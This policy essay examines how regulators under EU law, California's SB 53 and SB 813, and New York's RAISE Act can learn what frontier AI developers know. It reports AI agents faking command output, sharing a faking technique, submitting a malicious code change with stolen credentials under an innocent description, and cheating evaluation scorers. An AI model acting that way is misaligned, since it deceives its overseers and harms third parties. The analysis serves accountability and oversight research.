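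The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting its transcript afterwards. METR notes that a sufficiently ambitious forgery might not be visible in the transcript, though it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts. Forged paper records can also go unnoticed, but a person has to alter them, whereas an agent might alter its own transcript.

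### Handing the reading to AI

The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check properly. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The team ran twelve searches for particular behaviours across the full set, but had no time to work through much of the output from three of them.

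Some of the errors were systematic, because the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

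GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. A regulator could reduce that worry by having another company's model do the reading as well. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators still say they could not have done the work in the time available without it.

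They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers, who told them things that the July transcripts could not show. Several said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. One said that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain why they so readily took orders from strangers on the board, which a thousand pages of analysis had described without offering a cause.

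The investigators could not follow it up, because OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the origins of the behaviour in training. The questions also left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour, could take weeks or months. The transcripts are a nearly complete record of what the agents did in one week, but their disposition to do it came from earlier decisions about training, at least some of which people made.

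### Whether models hold tacit knowledge

The investigators often saw agents immediately understand a message that seemed to contain too little information to make sense on its own. METR suggests that this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The agents also shared know-how in writing. At least three agents seem to have faked a command's output before another did so with a method that caught on. That agent posted ready-to-use code with an explanation, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had used a technique of this kind. The laser builders of the 1970s could not learn from documents in this way, partly because a reader in Britain lacked the background of a writer in Canada, whereas copies of one model start with the same background.

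Whether this amounts to tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Chuma and colleagues use the term for information that shapes what a system retrieves and infers but that the system can't state. They leave open whether a machine can be a knower in Polanyi's personal sense. By their definition, a language model must hold a great deal of tacit knowledge, since its abilities are stored in billions of parameters that it can't read.

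Spangher and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They compared written criteria with a trained model on 317 million judgments, such as votes, prizes and acceptances, of 2.8 million texts in seven fields. The criteria captured at least 85 percent of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, though less on some individual tasks, and only 61 to 85 percent in fields such as creative writing and peer review. The peer review data include decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference, so AI researchers' judgments of one another's work are among the hardest to put into words.

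The trained model had learned something that the written criteria missed. When the researchers gave the criteria more weight, their models lost some of this unwritten knowledge, but the reverse did not happen. A developer that trains a model to satisfy a written rubric may therefore remove judgment that nobody knew how to write down.

Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64 percent of the time. These results favor the models because Anthropic had picked moments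 when the researcher did badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. This evidence suggests that the models have some of what researchers call taste, but less than the researchers do.

Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge gives a reason to doubt that a model could ever have all of it, because a model doesn't live in the community whose standards it applies. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria do worse when more people take part in a judgment, which fits his view, although the correlation is moderate (0.46). But their model also learned part of the community's taste from past verdicts without taking part in the community, which counts against his view. The disagreement would matter when the standards changed, because a researcher would hear about the change from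 colleagues, while a model would need new verdicts to learn from.

Holding a judgment is also different from being able to explain it. Chuma and colleagues discuss systems such as AlphaProof, in which a learned network suggests steps in a mathematical proof and a checking program verifies the result. The checker guarantees that the proof is right, but the sense of which lines were worth trying stays in the network. They use this to argue for their own memory design, which is a reason for some caution, but mathematicians have noticed a similar problem. Terence Tao has complained that some AI results now come from people who cannot answer questions about them. A model will always offer an explanation if asked, but the explanation, like the imagined engineer's rule, may be worse than the judgment behind it.

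In one respect a model is easier to examine than an engineer. A regulator could test it on ten thousand old loss curves instead of forty, more than any engineer would sit through, and check its stated reasons as well as its choices. But the regulator needs access to the model itself, not just transcripts. The agents behind about 95 percent of the Hugging Face attack were copies of an internal research model. After the incident OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its own researchers from using it, and the investigators could not question it.

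## What the law makes developers disclose, and what that leaves out

OpenAI invited METR's investigators in and agreed with them beforehand on the questions they would examine. A regulator without an invitation can learn only what the law lets it demand, and it will get most of its answers in writing. The European Union and California already make frontier developers disclose information about their models, and New York will follow in January 2027. How much a regulator learns from these laws depends a good deal on why it doesn't already have the knowledge.

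### Information requests under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious damage across the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees their developers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with the power to request documents and information.

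*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the documentation the Act requires a developer to draw up, and "any additional information" it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

This goes further than a right to inspect files. The Commission could ask what the imagined engineer's team had left out of its training data. If the question bore on compliance, the company would have to find out about the missing code and answer, even if no document recorded it. But the Commission must specify what it wants to know, so someone there would first have to suspect a gap. Von Hippel's engineers kept travelling to the plant because they, too, could not ask about things they did not yet suspect.

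Under Article 91, people legally authorised to represent the company, or its lawyers, answer the questions. The company remains fully responsible if a lawyer's answer is misleading, so the lawyer has a good reason to find the people who remember undocumented details, such as missing code. But the lawyer is still an intermediary, like the person who had all the details of the TEA laser but had never built one. An engineer who heard the question directly might point out that it was the wrong one, which a lawyer usually couldn't do.

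The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it sends a formal request. Article 91 doesn't specify who attends or what they discuss, so the Office could ask the developer to bring engineers. The fines the article mentions apply only to answers to the formal request, so people may speak more freely in the dialogue, but the company is less firmly committed to what they say.

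### Access like an employee's

The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* lets the Commission request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. Under these rules, access may cover the model's weights (its parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". On paper, this is more access than most outside evaluators have had.

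However, the phrase covers less than it seems to. Everything on the regulation's list is part of the model or the machinery around it. The list doesn't mention the colleagues employees can ask, the message history they can search or the record of past runs they can compare with. It does include "internal access", which the regulation doesn't define and the Commission might try to interpret broadly. But neither Article 92 nor the regulation expressly gives the Commission the right to question an engineer of its choice.

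Two other rules in the regulation involve a trade-off. The Commission can make a developer switch off any logging of what the Commission's testers do. This keeps the company from learning what the testers look for, but it also means nobody there will notice if the testers set up the model's tools badly, as they did in the imagined hacking test. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. The reasons for this rule are obvious, and it doesn't bar such people, but the best transcript readers will often have worked for a developer recently.

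### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Much of what the AI Office will read comes from a voluntary code. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can rely on it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market, although the Office can allow up to 15 business days' delay if it has an interim version. The only redactions allowed are those that national security law requires. Among other things, the report has to contain:

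- a high-level description of how the company developed the model, including the training method and data;
- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to go ahead;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how the company elicited the model's abilities;
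- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and many more if the AI Office asks.

The required justification makes a company write down things it might otherwise leave unrecorded. Anthropic said the basis for its judgment about Mythos Preview and automated research was hard to make legible. A signatory in that position would have to describe how it made the decision, and would probably have to mention the officer's conversations with staff. But the Code doesn't require it to say how many of them disagreed, so a company could comply with a few sentences that leave out any disagreement.

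The random samples are sensible because they let an experienced reader judge a test without relying on the company's summary. Five are usually enough to catch a common fault. If badly configured tools spoiled 40 percent of the attempts in a hacking test, five random transcripts would have a 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92 percent, chance of including at least one spoiled attempt. For something that happens in 5 percent of transcripts, the chance is only 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent, and the AI Office would need 59 transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. For something that happens in 1 percent, it would need 299. The Code allows the Office to ask for that many, and the Office should probably do so routinely for the most important tests.

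The company also draws the samples. A careful regulator could have it list every transcript by number first, and then choose the numbers itself.

The Code is weaker at covering what a company tried and gave up. Developers must describe the safety measures they have implemented, along with their limits. If 19 fixes failed before one passed, nothing clearly obliges the company to mention the failures. The report must also describe the model versions that the company sells or uses, so a memo about a checkpoint that was neither sold nor used may fall outside it. The AI Office could argue that the memo is a test result relevant to understanding the risks, but it wouldn't know the memo existed unless the company first decided it was relevant and disclosed it.

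Signatories must also keep records that the AI Office can request, including the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, and must retain some of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. The records would help a later investigator, but the company decides which decisions were key.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenues exceed $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators were involved.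 A system card can serve as that report.

SB 53 gives legal force to documents that the leading companies were already publishing. It lets them redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, which most readers of a system card cannot tell.

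The law also covers models that the public can't use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The disclosure sections give the office no power like Article 91's to ask a developer for the information behind the summary.

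Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how narrow the definition is. Most of its categories require death, injury, or harm from a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents faked the output of their own commands, but lawyers could argue about whether that met the definition. The EU Code's rules fit the break-in much better. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, and the Code lists cyberattacks as an example.

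California has since passed a second law, SB 813, to create independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists the bill as chaptered (enacted into state law) after a 67–6 Assembly vote on 30 August 2026. According to Senator McNerney's office, it takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary scheme in which a state agency oversees these organisations, with requirements to ensure they have the right expertise. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, analysing the bill before it passed, described two kinds of audit, one checking compliance with state law and the other applying an advanced safety standard. Assessing knowledge that depends on skill takes skilled auditors, but because the scheme is voluntary, they will probably see only what the developer agrees to show them.

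New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The RAISE Act, SB 53 and the EU Code all require developers to send regulators periodic private reports, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). There is less federal law on this. When SB 813 became law, Senator Jerry McNerney said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

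### Which duties reach which knowledge

| Duty | Kinds it can reach | What it misses | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU information requests** (Article 91) | Withheld; unrecorded, if the Commission asks the right question | Skill-dependent, strictly tacit | The request must specify the information, and representatives or lawyers answer |
| **EU evaluations** (Article 92) | Skill-dependent, if the testers are experienced | Unrecorded facts about how the company trained the model | The access covers the model and its systems, with no mention of staff |
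| **Model Reports** (EU Code) | Withheld; some unrecorded, since the company must write out its reasons | Abandoned fixes, unreleased checkpoints | The company judges what is relevant |
| **Incident reports** (EU Code) | Withheld and unrecorded facts about causes | Near misses unconnected to a serious incident | A serious incident has to happen first |
| **Model reports and internal-use summaries** (SB 53) | Part of what is withheld | Nearly everything else | The company summarises, and may redact what it publishes |
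| **Whistleblower protection** (SB 53) | Withheld and unrecorded | Whatever staff don't recognise as a danger or a violation | An employee has to come forward |
| **Voluntary audits** (SB 813) | Skill-dependent | Whatever the developer doesn't show | The developer can decline |

None of these duties reaches strictly tacit knowledge. They could get closer if regulators asked for the judgments themselves. For example, the Commission could use Article 91 to ask how many members of the training team, if any, had advised stopping the run, and what the team did next.

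### Follow-up questions

The easiest way to get more out of written disclosure is to ask follow-up questions, because authors include only what they think readers need. Questions help most with knowledge that nobody has written down, but they can also reveal the company's own mistakes. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risks in 2025, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training might make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor, whereas a demand for documents would have produced the mistaken account.

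The law makes such exchanges possible but slow. If a formal request and its answer take three weeks, and the regulator needs four rounds to learn what it wants to know, the exchange takes twelve weeks. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic published system cards for at least three models. By the time the last answer came, the question might be about a model that few people still used.

The EU's two-stage procedure offers a way round this. The AI Office could use the structured dialogue to learn from engineers what to ask, and then send an Article 91 request that makes the company confirm the important points formally. This confirmation is an attestation, a company's formal statement of something an evaluator learned informally. The Article 92 dialogue is particularly suited to this, because the text lists the developer's internal testing and safeguards as subjects. The AI Office would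 learn things that nobody had written down, and the company would risk a fine if its formal answer were misleading.

Sworn testimony is a stronger version of the same thing. A named engineer who must answer under penalty of perjury has a strong reason not to lie, and can't leave the answer to a lawyer. Testimony seems best suited to finding out what happened after something has gone wrong. It is a poor way for regulators to learn about things they don't know to ask about, because a good lawyer will advise the witness to answer only the question asked. The witness can then tell the truth but leave things out, as the laser scientist did with visitors.

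### Registers, incident reports and safety cases

A register of failed experiments would show how many attempts came before a successful safety test. Similarly, medical researchers register clinical trials before they start so that others can notice when the results never appear. An AI developer could log each proposed safety fix, and the test it had to pass, before running the test. When AI agents run the experiments, software could make the entries.

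Nobody would read a register that included every trial of a learning rate, so it would make more sense to limit it to safety fixes and tests for dangerous abilities that the company relies on in a report to a regulator. Companies would still argue about what counts as one attempt, and some would leave out early failures by calling them debugging. But a regulator would be better off with a count it distrusts than not knowing there were any failures.

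Companies must report near misses only in particular circumstances. Under the EU Code, a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework or update its Model Report, and incident reports must include near-miss patterns that seem connected to a serious incident. The Code has no separate duty to report near misses as they happen, and SB 53's duty to report incidents doesn't cover them. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report through the system. A similar system for AI would give staff a way to report odd agent behavior that monitoring software stopped in time.

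A recital in the Code gives a good reason to record such things early. Information about the events leading up to an incident is often dispersed, and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it realises that something serious has happened. The Code also requires signatories to say in their incident reports when they don't yet have a particular piece of information.

A safety case goes further than a report of results. It is a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The justification in a Model Report is close to a safety case, especially since the company must add the conditions under which the justification would fail. Safety cases help regulators because the argument has to include its premises. Writing it out step by step would make it harder for a company to omit a premise, as Anthropic did in the Risk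 Report that METR reviewed.

A safety case contains only what the company knows it is relying on. The workers who made Fogbank could have written a good account of the process without mentioning the impurity it depended on, because they did not know it mattered. So regulators should treat a safety case mainly as a list of things to question and test. Its most honest entries may be those that state when the company expects to be wrong.

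### Whistleblowers

All of these instruments except whistleblower protection depend on the company's cooperation. A protected employee can tell a regulator something the company would rather keep secret. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employers about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts these protections in a new chapter of the state's Labor Code.

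The incident-reporting provisions refer to "covered employees", so an engineer who watches training runs would first have to check whether she is one. The EU Code is broader and covers anyone with information from work done for the company. However, it lists non-retaliation as one example of what indicates a healthy risk culture, which is weaker than a duty not to retaliate. EU staff can also rely on a separate whistleblower directive.

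The laws protect people who report dangers and violations, but much useful knowledge concerns neither. The three people who remember the missing training data may see nothing wrong with what they did. The engineer who thinks a run looks slightly off would risk her career by reporting a feeling that might mean nothing. Whistleblowing is most likely to reveal withheld knowledge, particularly an obviously important memo like the one about the chemistry checkpoint. It does much less to reveal knowledge that only looks important when combined with something else. A regulator would usually discover that kind of knowledge by asking.

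### When exposure makes people write less

Requiring more disclosure can also lead employees to write less down. If a regulator may one day read a message, an employee who thinks a safety fix does nothing has a reason to say so on a call instead. This follows from Cowan, David and Foray's argument. Nobody appears to have measured the effect at AI companies, so its size is unknown. It would be hard to detect from outside, because a record that leaves out concerns looks much like one from a company where few arose.

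SB 53 gives developers some reasons to be candid and some to be vague. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may encourage vague wording, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so a candid report need not become public. The EU Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

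Confidentiality has limits in Europe. Once the Commission has notified a developer of preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, it must give the developer's chosen outside lawyers and experts access to the documents on the Commission's file, normally without redactions. The lawyers may not pass the documents on to their client, and the Commission can withhold some in exceptional circumstances. Even so, a rival company or former employee might hesitate to send the Commission a frank memo if the developer's lawyers and experts could read it.

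The usual remedy for missing records is to require developers to create them as well as hand them over. The Code requires this for key decisions. The requirement works best for plain facts, such as who approved a release and when, but it can't make anyone write candidly. A missing memo matters less if an official asks the team what they were worried about, which is another reason to combine documents with questions. AI agents' transcripts may also reduce the problem, though staff can still discuss the awkward parts elsewhere.

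### Whether documents could be enough

The policy researcher Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments can oversee frontier AI without building large new agencies. He calls frontier development "relatively legible to the law without a massive near-term boost in state capacity" because so few companies do it. He proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. SB 813 also relies on private assessors under state oversight.

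Ball is right that the companies are easy to find, since there are few of them, they are rich, and their models are famous. But an agency can know which companies to write to and still not know what to ask, and his argument is only about finding the companies. He himself says that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. He also wants oversight to apply to whole companies, including their research practices and internal processes, because models change almost weekly. The certifying bodies would need to know a good deal about how each developer works, and they probably could not learn all of it from documents.

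Voluntary reviews provide some better evidence for relying on documents. Anthropic showed METR an unredacted version of its 2025 sabotage report, and METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. One commentator argued that a detailed risk report, checked by outside reviewers with moderate access, can probably give a reasonably accurate picture of current risk if companies don't brazenly lie. That seems a fair reading of what happened. The commentator was unsure how well this would work once the risk was large and the pressure greater, and worried that a company might pick a biased reviewer. METR said it had to take many claims on trust, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

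The moderate access in that case included written follow-ups and interviews with employees, so the example supports combining documents with questions but gives little evidence about documents alone. Charnock and colleagues make the more modest argument that written disclosures create a record against which people can check later claims. If a company states today how many hours its agents run unsupervised, it can't easily say next year that it has always been careful. The record is useful even if nobody properly understands the document when it arrives.

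The strongest reason to doubt that documents will remain enough is that AI development has changed. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulation was easier when companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A government could track who was buying the chips and electricity, and scaling laws gave a rough idea of how capable a model would be before anyone had tested it. Writing in January 2025, Caputo thought that companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason at length before answering, and that capabilities would become harder to predict from outside and come from a wider range of companies.

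Lawmakers have partly adapted. SB 53 counts the computing used for reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold, but the threshold only determines which companies must report. The EU Code requires companies to tell the AI Office about developments that change the risks, such as new scaling laws and chains of thought that people find harder to read. In the pretraining era, an outsider could infer something useful from a company's inputs, and much of the relevant theory was public. The later stages of training are much less public, so a regulator now has to get more of what it needs from inside the company. Ball noticed the same change and concluded that regulators should watch companies instead of models. This is compatible with Caputo's point that it has become hard to see what companies are doing.

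Reporting duties are vaguest for internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what developers must disclose about models they use for their own research, and propose questions on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The questions include how long models usually work without human steering, whether the company has tested a model's ability to consistently fool its monitors, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. Sensitive answers would go to regulators or trusted third parties, and the public would get summaries. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers report benchmark scores with every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

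These are good questions because each has an answer that can be found and that few companies now publish. Requiring answers would put unrecorded knowledge on record, and some companies might learn something about themselves. The authors admit that a developer may not want to reveal how little its staff check, and that the risk of embarrassment can't be removed entirely. A regulator would also still be unsure how much weight to give the answer about human review. A company could truthfully report that an expert had looked at 90 percent of changes, but an official would have to meet some of those experts and ask them to explain a few of the changes to find out whether they had understood what they approved.

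## What outsiders learn by testing a model themselves

A regulator that doubts a company's written answers can test the model directly. Since a copy of a model behaves like the original, an outside tester may find things that nobody at the company wrote down or noticed. How much the tester finds depends on which parts of the model the company gives access to and on the tester's skill at drawing out what the model can do.

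The argument about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Outside audits of the leading models were then mostly black-box, meaning that auditors could only send inputs and read outputs. The paper argued that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and will miss rare failures such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour). They also can't study a model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

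Later the same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which lets auditors repeat queries easily, use the same method on any model, and get results that reflect how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage looks weaker now that models have become better at noticing tests. When AISI ran an agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures.

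### From the public interface to the weights

A tester with an ordinary account can learn a lot about how a model behaves, since they can ask as many questions as they can pay for. They can also compare companies without asking their permission. Gray Swan, a startup that says it funds its public assessments itself, tested models from many developers in 25 scenarios where they could cheat a scoring program. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. Gray Swan isn't a complete outsider, since it has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

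However, the version of a model available to the public may differ from the one the company tested. OpenAI's published hacking results for GPT-6 Astra reflect a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration. Someone who repeated the tests from an ordinary account might mostly measure how often the model refuses.

An interface without safeguards removes that problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways to provide one: a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to switch off the safety filters. Either lets the tester distinguish a model that won't do something from one that can't. The tester must also be able to contain the model. During a routine hacking evaluation, AISI's agents took sustained, unsanctioned action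 against real people and organisations, and AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations.

Raw reasoning text is the model's chain of thought without editing or summary. It can show that a model failed because a tool was broken, or that it suspected a test. But how much a tester can trust it depends on how the company trained the model. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing its behaviour. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company refrains from training against the chain of thought, which a tester can't establish by reading the text.

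Fine-tuning means training the model a little more on examples the tester chooses. It can bring out skills that no prompt had revealed, so it gives a better idea of the most a determined misuser could get from the model. Charnock and colleagues class it as grey-box access, along with reading the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word fragment. Reading these probabilities can greatly reduce the number of tries a tester needs. If a model would give a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who could only ask would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, while one who could read the probabilities would find it in a single try.

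A tester with access to checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can learn some of the model's history. By running one test on copies from ten points in training, it can find out roughly when a behaviour appeared. It could also discover for itself that an earlier copy gave more help with dangerous chemistry than the released one, as the imagined company's memo recorded. If a behaviour appears between the sixth copy and the seventh, the tester still won't know the cause, but it will know which weeks of training to ask about.

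A tester with the weights can watch and alter the model's internal state while it works, and look there for signs that the model represents a statement as a lie. The EU's AI Office can request weights under Article 92, and anyone can download the weights of open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out with no company involvement. A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and let testers run whatever they like on them, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Research on interpreting a model's internal state is still young, though, so a regulator without suitable staff could learn little more from the weights than from the public interface.

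Besides access to a model's weights, Casper and colleagues asked for "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests. Each level of access to the model itself lets a tester discover more about what it does and could do, but almost none reveals anything about how the company made it.

### Elicitation

Developers' biggest advantage over outsiders is in elicitation. Their staff have worked with the model for weeks or months, know which tools and formats it met in training, and have seen its best scores, so they are likely to notice when a test run has gone badly. Outsiders typically have to test an unfamiliar model by a deadline.

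When a tester asks a model to break into a program, the result depends on both the instructions and the scaffold. A model that hasn't been told it can work for hours might stop after ten minutes and describe what it would try next. If the scaffold cuts long outputs short, the model may never receive the error message it needs. Anthropic's experimental scaffold more than doubled the speed-up that Opus 4.6 achieved on the low-level code task.

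Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that breaks into a computer on 2 percent of its attempts will probably fail if it gets only one, but has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Which figure a regulator should use depends on whether a misuser could recognise success. Someone breaking into a computer knows at once when an attempt has worked and can ignore the failures, but someone following instructions for a dangerous chemical may be unable to pick out the one good answer in 50.

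Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write before the test ends. A model that needs 30 million tokens to do a task will score zero on it if the tester allows only 10 million. AISI found that raising the budget changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast frontier models appear to improve. It also concluded, from work with the security company Irregular, that evaluators need large token budgets to understand the hacking skills of recent models. If newer models make better use of extra tokens, a low budget holds them back more than it does older models, and progress looks slower than it is. This is the most awkward effect for a regulator.

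Scoring can matter even more than the budget. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to find the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those runs:

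| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of the estimates robust. Unlike the sapphire measurements, these can easily come out too high, because a model can get the right answer without doing the task. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. So testers have to push a model hard enough to avoid underestimating it, then check that its successes are real, which usually means reading transcripts.

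Some elicitation skill can be passed on in writing or as software. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex scaffold, written for outside assessors. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at scale, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a tool that continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise. But an outsider who uses all of these correctly may still not know whether a low score is the best the model can do.

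The simplest remedy is for the company to disclose its own best score on the same task and the number of attempts it took. Even a yes or no on whether its results contradict the outsiders' findings would help. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had a reason to keep trying, as Glasgow did with its sapphire.

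Outside testers have some advantages over developers. A professional hacker or a virologist may get more out of a model in their field than its developer's generalists can. Developers also have a commercial motive to elicit a model's best performance on coding benchmarks, but little motive to do so when a high score would delay a release. Testers that work with several companies develop a feel for what good performance looks like, though Charnock and colleagues note that these testers could inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one developer to another. That risk may make companies reluctant to work closely with them.

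### How long outsiders get

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological skills, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary industry standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the EU Code gives the same figure for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

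In a week, testers can run tests they already have. They usually lack the time to build a scaffold for the new model, rerun tests that failed for trivial reasons, or design a test for something odd they noticed on the third day. The company's staff learned about the model through that kind of trial and error. However, longer access can leave testers with detailed knowledge of a version that nobody will use, because the company may keep changing the model.

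Government institutes have done better than most outsiders, but their access depends on politics. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but was refused access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to that model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had reversed that decision by 11 October. The next day, Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its early access, according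 to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

An institute that misses one model loses both the results for that model and a point of comparison for the next, because its staff judge each new model partly against the last one.

Much less is public about American government testing. An executive order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order assigned the testing framework to a group led by the National Security Agency, which has published no criteria. The framework is for evaluating cybersecurity risks, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether they took part, according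 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

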